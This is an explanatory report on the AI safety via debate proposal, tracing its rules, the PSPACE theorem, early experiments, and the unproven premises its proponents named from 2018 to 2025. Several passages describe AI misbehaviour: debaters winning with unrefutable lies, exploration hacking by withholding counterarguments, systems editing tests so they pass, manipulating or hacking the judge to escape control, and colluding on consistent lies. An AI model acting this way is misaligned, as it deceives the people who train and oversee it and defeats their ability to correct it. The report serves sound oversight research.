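# What AI safety via debate has to assume: how its proponents described the unproven premises, 2018–2025

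## What AI safety via debate is and what it has to assume

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems that know more or can do more than the people who supervise them. Two systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. If honest argument wins under these rules, a person can reward the right answer without being able to find or check it alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have since revised the rules. The proposal still depends on open assumptions, which are premises that its proponents say nobody has proved or shown by experiment.

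### Supervising work that people cannot check

Much of AI training works by having a person or a program score what the system does, then making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks by how hard they are to score. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, for the system to imitate. A person can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can easily judge them by watching. In the hardest cases, a person can neither demonstrate the task nor judge the result, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle to notice.

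Some ordinary professional work already comes close to being too hard for people to check unaided. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several plausible choices, and has to meet some unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very difficult to judge directly. Li and colleagues also note that wrong feedback can teach AI systems to cheat. In slightly faulty training set-ups for software engineering, the systems often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty has spread to settings unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "scalable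 oversight" for the task of giving correct training feedback on work that people cannot check unaided.

One remedy is to have a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's work. The person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer the reply. In debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the person has enough to decide. The standard comparison is to the board game Go. A novice who cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good can watch a second copy of AlphaZero play its best countermove, follow the game to the end, and count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the paper, also compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

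### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

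The judge is a human or, because human time is expensive, a model trained to imitate human verdicts. The human follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". The debaters choose their own sides, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They debate during training, and once the system is in use, it can give its answer without a debate.

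The 2018 paper gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge swings back to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty does not end the debate, because the judge can feel sure without knowing a fact that matters, as might have happened here after Bob's first answer and again after Alice's objection.

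Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through the debate. If she did, she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska, and she would lose. This rule would be unnatural in a conversation between friends, but it keeps debates short. The full case for a destination is a tree of all the points, counterpoints and further replies, and it is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and that path is evidence about the whole tree because two strong opponents chose it.

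The judge in this example doesn't need to know how long it takes to get a passport. The judge can accept Bob's figure of two weeks because Alice, who wants to win, does not contest it. Her silence is evidence for the figure only if she could have found any error and the judge would have believed her. Irving and colleagues summarize this in what they call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

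### Equilibrium and self-play

The argument for debate is about how skilled players would play, which its proponents describe using the idea of an equilibrium. A game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays the same. Suppose the vacation debate stopped after the two opening answers and the judge could correctly rank any two destinations. If Alice named anything but the best destination, Bob could name a better one and win. Her only safe opening is therefore the best destination, so self-interest alone leads her to the right answer. An honest equilibrium is one in which both debaters give honest answers. Games can have several equilibria, some worse than others, so one honest equilibrium would not be enough. In 2018, proponents hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in all of them.

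The debaters would reach equilibrium through self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself. Training strengthens whatever led to a win, and each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. Programs that learned this way have reached superhuman strength at Go. But self-play can fail to find an equilibrium even when the game has one. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that it had no theoretical guarantee about how self-play would perform. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, hope only for an approximate equilibrium, in which both debaters play their best strategies most of the time. They apply the term to a model's policy, its way of playing across all debates, rather than to its moves in a single debate.

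### P, NP and PSPACE

The theoretical case for debate borrows from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if the solution is hard to find. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) gives the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve but takes seconds to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) uses the task of finding 300 Facebook users who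 are all friends with one another. Anyone can verify such a group pair by pair, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026.

PSPACE is widely suspected to be a larger class. It contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* points out that a program can reuse memory but not time. Deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem. A computer could work through every line of play while holding only the current one in memory, though this might take impractically long.

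Irving and colleagues connect these classes to training by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*. If *H* has to answer the question *q* itself, the method reaches only P. If an AI system proposes a solution and *H* checks it, the method reaches NP. Now let Alice make a statement *x* and let Bob reply with *y*. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

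that is, when there is some statement she can make such that *H* sides with her whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and when the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE. This theorem was the main theoretical encouragement in 2018. It describes perfect players with unlimited computing power, and its proponents presented it as an analogy.

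### Five questions about the premises

Turning that theorem into a usable training method requires premises that fall under five questions. Is the judge good enough? Is honesty the winning strategy? Can training find that strategy? Can hard questions be broken into steps a judge can check? Does good behaviour in training continue after deployment?

The first assumption concerns the judge, because every reward depends on the verdict. People may favour conclusions they already hold, or fail to follow an argument whose terms they do not know. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that a debater can learn to exploit. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives some mathematical reason to take the worry seriously. It models debaters who do not know the judge's standards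 in advance and have to infer them from verdicts. For any constant *d* above 1, the paper constructs a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in *k* rounds on the same problem, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels. The result covers the worst case, in which the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm, so it does not contradict the expectation that random errors average out.

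Even a perfectly careful judge would not be enough to make honesty the winning strategy, because the judge relies on each debater to refute the other's false claims. A debater might win with a false claim that its opponent lacks the time or computing power to refute. The best-known example is the obfuscated argument, a flawed argument for a false answer in which neither debater can feasibly find the flaw. Such an argument defeats debate's central claim even when both debaters know that the answer is wrong.

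Even if honesty is a winning strategy, training still has to find it. Lechner and colleagues object that most theoretical work on debate skips this step, since a winning strategy may exist that no learner can find. They construct cases in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. These cases are mathematical constructions, not observations of language models, but they show that a separate argument is needed that training will find the winning strategy. A capable model might also obstruct training through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain behaviour so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might hold back good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. Buhl and colleagues therefore asked for an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model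 has not passed up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried, but they did not know how to obtain one.

In recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims and pursue only one disputed branch. An example from the 2018 paper works the same way. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. She also says how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about thirty rounds. Counting primes suits the method unusually well, and Buhl and colleagues doubt that every truth can be broken down like this, since a researcher's sense of which project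 is promising may come from long exposure to examples and be impossible to defend step by step. Some newer versions of debate also need stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities given to subclaims do not change the final answer.

Once in use, a system meets situations that its training did not contain, and a system that behaved well only because it was in training may stop doing so. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that debate supplies a training signal for complex goals but does not try to make those goals robust, which it left to other techniques. The 2025 account addresses more of the problem, but only for a low-stakes setting, where a small number of bad actions can do only limited harm and training continues while the system is in use. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting, but much of the evidence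 is still missing.

The argument holds only if every one of these questions has a favourable answer. For example, thorough exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things. With a bad judge, a model that tries every strategy may simply become better at misleading.

### The proponents and their critics

The proponents are the researchers who proposed debate or developed it as a route to alignment, regardless of employer. Besides the 2018 paper's three authors, they include Beth Barnes, whose work with Christiano revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, and Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the safety case with Irving. People outside this group also use the word "debate". Sam Bowman, presenting a later offshoot in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, credits the 2018 paper and related work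 by Irving, Amanda Askell, Barnes and Evan Hubinger, and cautions that others may mean something different by the term.

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the OpenAI paper of 2018, Google DeepMind's *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* of 2023 (with Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras), and the UK AI Security Institute's safety case of 2025. These accounts of what debate assumes are therefore partly one researcher's revisions, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. But when Irving and his co-authors came to state a premise more cautiously, that is good evidence that they found they could not defend the stronger version.

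Critics charge that anyone who assumes a sound judge, a game in which honesty is the winning strategy, and training that finds and keeps honest play has already assumed an aligned system. This report examines whether debate reduces alignment to smaller problems that researchers can solve, or restates it as a list of assumptions.

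## 2018: the original proposal and its list of reasons to worry

The 2018 paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, Irving and colleagues thought, researchers could hope for three further things. The first is that in every equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details and counterarguments that the other missed. The second is that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network in many small steps, should find an approximate equilibrium through self-play and stay close to it. The third is that debaters at equilibrium would be about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures. Developers are less likely to use a safe method if it produces weaker systems.

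The central claim does not guarantee any of these hopes. Even if liars would lose to perfect opponents, there might be no training method that produces good debaters. A system that does learn to debate well may also use some of its capacity for debating, while a rival system uses that capacity to find answers.

Later in 2018, the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* restated debate's central assumption as the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying. Debate needs more than this, because a debater who finds the truth easy to tell may still be unable to refute an opponent's lie. The agenda left open whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

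### The PSPACE theorem

Stated exactly, the theorem that connects debate to PSPACE is that for any problem in the class, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play, over a polynomial number of statements, gives the right answer. The published proof takes two sentences, because it relies on a textbook result that formulas alternating between "there is" and "for every" can express every PSPACE problem. The underlying idea is to settle a dispute about a long computation by repeatedly cutting the computation in half:

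1. Take a yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with *m* bits of memory, where *m* grows polynomially with the size of the question. Everything that affects the computer's next step counts as part of the *m* bits. The memory has at most 2^*m* possible states, and a computer that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so this one finishes within 2^*m* steps. If it finishes early, treat it as standing still for the remaining steps.
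2. Alice claims that the computer ends at "yes". She states what its memory contains halfway through the run.
3. Her claim now has two parts: that the computer gets from the start to her halfway state, and that it gets from there to "yes". If the whole claim is false, at least one part is false, whatever halfway state she named. Bob picks a part to dispute.
4. Alice names the state halfway through the disputed part, Bob picks again, and they continue. After *m* rounds, a single step of the computation remains, and the judge checks it.

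Alice wins by always naming the true states if the true answer is yes, and Bob wins by always disputing a false part if it is no. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10^30 steps, but a debate about the result takes only 100 rounds. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because finding the winner of a debate is like finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go.

A small case of the prime-counting debate illustrates the same method. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

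| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and declares Bob the winner. Until then, the judge has only had to check that Alice's counts add up. Alice had to put the extra prime somewhere, and Bob would have followed it wherever she put it. If she had claimed six and divided the count truthfully, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

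### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem idealizes both the judge, who has limited computing power but never makes a mistake, and the debaters, who have unlimited computing power.

The prime-counting game shows why the debaters' power matters. Bob has to know the true count in at least one half of the range to know which half to dispute. Suppose he can count primes only in ranges of up to about a million numbers, Alice can count much further, and they disagree about a range of about a billion. Bob has to guess ten times before the range is small enough for him to count. If Alice has hidden one extra prime in her count, he has about a one in a thousand chance of picking the half that contains it every time.

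Irving and colleagues recognized that if one debater was too strong, it could tell lies that the other could not refute. They proposed self-play to keep the debaters equally matched. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. This would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The problem of lies that can be discovered but not refuted later became the obfuscated arguments problem, which led proponents to retreat from the PSPACE result in 2020.

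Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras stated the 2018 assumption more bluntly in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They wrote that the original framework needed an honest debater that could simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do.

The theorem also lets the designer choose the judge, with a different algorithm for each problem, whereas human judges can't be designed this way. Irving and colleagues took the theorem to suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. The theorem doesn't establish such a threshold for judges who make mistakes, because its judge makes none. The idea still appeared in later work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits it to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, and in *When does debate help a weak judge?*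 (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat a single AI adviser only when the AI judge was above a certain level of capability.

Later theory has strengthened the result in another respect, by showing how little the judge needs to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the three values involved in that step, which comes to 23 bits for a computation with about a million steps. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size, and the paper proves that logarithmic reading is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. Reading so little would save human time, but the proof still relies on the idealizations that the debaters are all-powerful and the judge never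 errs.

### The comparison with amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with the idea of debate while trying to understand amplification, another method that Christiano had proposed for supervising AI on hard questions. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Training then teaches the system to give the combined answer directly. The process is recursive because the system can handle each subquestion in the same way.

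Debate and amplification correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, one based on games of polynomial length and the other on recursion of polynomial depth, so Irving and colleagues expected them to have similar power. The main difference is who chooses the subquestions. In basic amplification, a model learns to ask what people would ask, while in debate an opponent is rewarded for finding the weak point in an argument, which helps when a person wouldn't know where to look.

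Debate can also require fewer steps than amplification. If the judge can compare any two of 1,024 vacation destinations, debate needs only the two opening answers to choose the best one, while amplification needs ten levels of pairwise comparisons. This advantage disappears if developers also train amplification's questioner as an opponent.

Debate and amplification also both rely on a human judge and need lies to be easier to expose than to tell. In debate, an opponent has to expose them by argument, while in basic amplification a person has to do it by asking questions. Both methods would suffer if people turned out to be poor judges, so amplification was not an independent fallback.

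### The MNIST experiment

The paper's one machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with pixels in place of arguments. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few non-black pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen pixels, then left it fixed. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four.

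The debaters saw the whole image. The experimenters assigned one to argue for the true digit and the other to lie. Each named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge found more likely. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar had a fair chance because the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded.

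The honest debater's success depended heavily on making the liar commit to a digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, it was 51.0%, barely better than with random pixels. Commitment prevents the liar from changing its claim to fit the pixels already revealed, much as Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii.

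The experiment left most of the premises untested. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them. A search program, not a trained debater, picked each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, so the experiment provides no evidence that training finds honest play. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not have to reason better, and the judge had no language or convictions. The rule about which pixels could be chosen also affected the outcome. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because debaters could choose only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the gap where a stroke of an 8 should have been.

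Random pixels were also a weak baseline. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* later reran the experiment, showing the judge four of an image's 36 cells, and added a comparison with consultancy, in which a single agent chooses all the evidence. With a judge trained on random cells, the agent named the right class more often under debate than under consultancy, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six sets of images. But debate was at most 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible selection of cells. When the experimenters instead trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would face, no version of debate meaningfully beat consultancy. Much of the 2018 gain may therefore have had little to do with opposition between debaters. The experimenters attribute this partly to the use of images, where random evidence usually favours the truth.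 Random lines from a book would be much less helpful in answering a question about it.

Irving and colleagues also built a website on which two people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel to a human judge. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so if he didn't, that was evidence she was telling the truth. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won. The players usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie takes effort. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues called all these experiments quite preliminary.

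### Ten reasons to worry

Most of the paper analyses the concept, and its longest list describes ways debate could fail. Sorting the ten worries under the five questions shows where the authors thought evidence could come from. Some worries relate to more than one question. The worry about performance fits none of them because it concerns whether anyone would use debate.

| Worry | Question it bears on | Where the 2018 paper left it |
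|---|---|---|
| People believe what they want to hear | Judge | Empirical, with several possible remedies |
| People cannot follow the debate | Judge | Empirical |
| Honesty may not be the best policy | Honesty, steps | Open, though debates between humans could teach a great deal |
| Debaters may lose performance | None of the five | Open, with reasons for hope |
| Play near equilibrium may be dishonest | Honesty, training | Open, with a hope "far from a solid argument" |
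| Training may be unstable | Training | Open, with no theory of convergence |
| Debates may not settle | Steps | Measurable |
| A debater may hack the judge or the code | Judge, training | Perhaps detectable at first, but not in every case |
| Random simulation defeats the protocol | Steps | Explicitly open |
| Training to convince sounds like training to deceive | Honesty | Open, since attempted fixes made the design worse |

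Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, improving the instructions, teaching people to judge, and identifying the questions that people judge badly. They also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

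People do respond to such tactics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit people's tendency to be swayed by early information. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect was statistically significant for the four tactics together but not for any one of them. The study probably overstates how well an average trick works, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The 2018 design also relies mainly on the opponent to protect against a biased judge by exposing such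 tricks, but the opponent had no chance to do so here because the researchers left its statements unchanged.

A judge may also be unable to understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge has to check only whether one statement follows from three others. A person can sometimes do this without knowing the technical terms, just as anyone can see that if all florps are glims and this is a florp, it is a glim. Alice can't keep rejecting one statement after another, because she has already said where the first mistake is. But Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looked logical but had a hidden flaw.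 They also worried about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge could follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still be good enough, but people may make more mistakes when they see only fragments.

Debaters should say so when a question is too hard to settle. The judge would reward them for admitting ignorance only if they could defend the admission, since otherwise pleading ignorance would win every debate. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and to rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance acceptable but thought successful lies could be disastrous. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice a case where Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob could not win by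 pointing this out.

The security worry is an extreme case of the weakness of human judges, in which a very capable debater might manipulate a person into doing something dangerous through text alone. Irving and colleagues thought that one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so they proposed keeping statements short to give Bob time to point out the attack. However, the theorem lets statements grow with the question, and if they have to stay short, large questions need many more of them. A debater might also hack the software so that both sides win forever, which would leave Bob no reason to object. Developers might catch early, clumsy attempts of either kind, but not a misaligned system whose first successful attack frees it from their control.

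Even with an unbiased judge, honesty might not be the winning strategy. A good argument may depend on methods of reasoning that the judge does not know. If the judge had never encountered probability theory, a debater who wanted to use it would first have to convince the judge that it was sound, and this might be impossible. Scoring debates only as wins and losses also creates an incentive to be dishonest. In Go, a player who is behind often starts a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater might mislead the judge for the same reason. Scores between −1 and 1 could discourage this, but the judge would have to provide more information.

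Rewarding debaters for convincing people also sounds like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues kept the competition rather than reward both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies. They pointed out that AI systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can already learn to fool whatever scores them. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the danger is not specific to debate.

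The argument about equilibrium describes perfect play, which no real system will reach. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to equilibrium would miss some arguments but not try to mislead. They did not know whether training would keep debaters close to equilibrium. In one possible cycle, both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so that when one starts lying again, it wins. Training against older versions of the model might prevent this. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, used such a pool of opponents, but later versions did not.

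Debate might also produce weaker systems than other methods, because a model may need extra capacity to argue well on top of knowing the answer. It also needs human verdicts, which are slower to collect than results from a simulated environment. Irving and colleagues replied that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, so debate might improve a model's reasoning. They added that people may not want answers that no system can explain, and that a somewhat slower route to powerful AI would be acceptable if it were safer.

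Some questions are hard to break into steps. A debate follows one line of argument, but many conclusions depend on several pieces of weak evidence taken together. One debater can summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. This works well when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as the addition used in counting primes, but it is less clear that it works otherwise. A related danger is that each new statement swings the judge to the other side, right up to the end of the debate. This was the only worry on the list that the authors said could be measured directly, by asking judges for their opinion after each statement.

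The halving method fails when the simulation involves randomness. Suppose the question is what typically happens in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice reports 100 heads. Bob cannot win by disputing any single toss, because heads is plausible each time. He could point to the implausible total, but Irving and colleagues did not believe that every misleading simulation contains such an obvious flaw. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the theorem hold, but real debaters probably could not learn the resulting game. Irving and colleagues left the problem open, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a repair for random simulation in 2023.

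None of the ten worries is mainly about how a system behaves after deployment. *AI safety via debate* left three problems to other methods: robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model fail; distributional shift, where the situations a system meets in use differ from those in training; and safe exploration, or avoiding harm while a system tries out new behaviour during training. The paper also warned that training by debate could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium were aligned.

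## 2019: whether people are good enough judges

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) said that only experiments could settle whether people judge debates well enough, but its experiments with people were informal games about cats and dogs. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (February 2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, proposed a research programme to find out. They set aside how well training would work and restated what debate needs as a hypothesis about the judge: if both debaters play optimally, the answers are true and useful. "Optimally" here means in the way most convincing to a human, so if a false argument convinces the judge more than any true one, the optimal debater will use the false one.

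### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's existing inclinations, good or bad. One of their examples is hiring. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned White-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name alone changed the chance of a reply. Suppose a debater argues against a candidate for reasons that depend on the name, and the opponent points this out. A judge who doesn't want to be biased will discount the argument and reach a better verdict than without the debate. But a judge who is comfortable with the prejudice will reward the debater who appeals to it, and training will then make debaters better at appealing to it.

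This suggests a threshold above which debate corrects a judge's mistakes and extends the judge's reasoning, and below which it makes the mistakes worse. In a 2018 talk, Askell had called the idea speculative and described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness", so a judge needs good motives as well as good reasoning. Irving and Askell called the threshold only an intuition and warned that there might be a very wide range of judges between those who clearly succeed and those who clearly fail. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on, if it exists.

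In the April talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) described the threshold for being a good enough judge as "mostly an educated guess" that Christiano shared. Irving's impression was that people are close to it. To explain what would be a strange coincidence, Irving noted that life evolved slowly for about four billion years before humans took over the world in about 70,000, perhaps because they had just become good enough at reasoning. But the ability to build a civilization may have little to do with the ability to judge a debate between much stronger minds. Irving wanted to measure the margin for error, and had tried to model the threshold mathematically without a satisfactory result. Irving proposed taking questions with known answers, paying debaters more for a successful lie than for successful honesty, and seeing how large the difference could get before honesty lost.

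The model that imitates human verdicts poses a further difficulty. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that debate assumes judging is easier than debating. If the judge model needed human-level ability before it could train the debaters, developers would first have to align it by some other method. Irving hoped that checking whether one statement fits with the next would take much less ability than a long chain of reasoning, but he called the problem unresolved. This problem is close to the critics' charge that debate presupposes an aligned system.

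### What counts as a right answer

A judge can be wrong only if there is a right answer. Irving and Askell define the right answer as what a person would say if someone had pointed out their biases, they had all the knowledge in the world, and they could think for as long as they liked. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy. They doubt that this is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mix of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part. Removing the errors might not leave a single answer. They expect some disagreements between people and cultures to survive any amount of reflection, and hope that an AI system could recognize these and either choose an action that is reasonable on every view or do nothing.

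### Seven questions for social scientists

Language models could not hold a serious debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. The debaters would need practice, since honesty might otherwise win only because the liars were bad at lying. The experimenters would have to know the answer to a question that the judge could not already answer. Each question would also need a plausible false answer, some facts the judge could check, and a full argument too long to fit into the debate. These requirements are hard to meet together, partly because experts in a subject may have little experience of lying about it. Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that would make debate look sound when it was not.

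They listed seven questions:

1. How well do people judge debates by default?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can people learn to judge better?
5. Which kinds of questions do people answer best?
6. Would restrictions on what debaters may say make debates easier to judge?
7. How can several people judge better together?

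The third question is especially important because debate is meant for questions that nobody can check, but researchers can test judges only on questions with checkable answers. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges". They had in mind the psychologist Philip Tetlock's superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Short training in probability had improved people's forecasts even a year or two later. But forecasts can be checked against later events, and judgments of debates on uncheckable questions cannot.

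Voting has its own threshold: a majority of several judges is more reliable than one judge only when the individual judges are right more than half the time. If eleven judges make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each judge has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Voting also doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share.

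In its 2019 announcement *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI advertised full-time jobs for social scientists to work on the programme and reported on a workshop that its researchers had helped organize at Stanford.

### Two debates between experts

Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, in which one expert told the truth, another lied, and a layperson judged. One debate was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP is the counterpart of P for algorithms that make random choices, which may sometimes be wrong but must answer every question correctly with a probability comfortably above one half, such as two-thirds. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes are equal, which would mean that random choices don't let polynomial-time algorithms solve any more problems.

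The debaters, one honest and one lying, could quote a snippet of a definition from Wikipedia, but not from a page that answered the question. To keep tone of voice and hesitation from giving the liar away, they wrote out a transcript for other laypeople to read, with little input from the layperson judging in the room. Even the judge in the room misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding, though it would have been easy to do. Irving and Askell concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

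In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logic circuit output "true". The liar claimed that Shor's algorithm, a real method for factoring numbers, could solve it very quickly. The honest debater kept asking for details until the liar described a step that subtracts a small amount from one amplitude and adds it to another. Amplitudes are numbers whose squared sizes are probabilities, so the squares have to add up to 1. The honest debater used algebra and one sentence from Wikipedia to show that the step breaks this rule. For example, moving 0.1 from an amplitude of 0.8 to one of 0.6 makes both 0.7, and the squares then add up to only 0.98. The judge had complained that much of the discussion was "over my head", but still identified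 the liar, as did everyone who later read the transcript.

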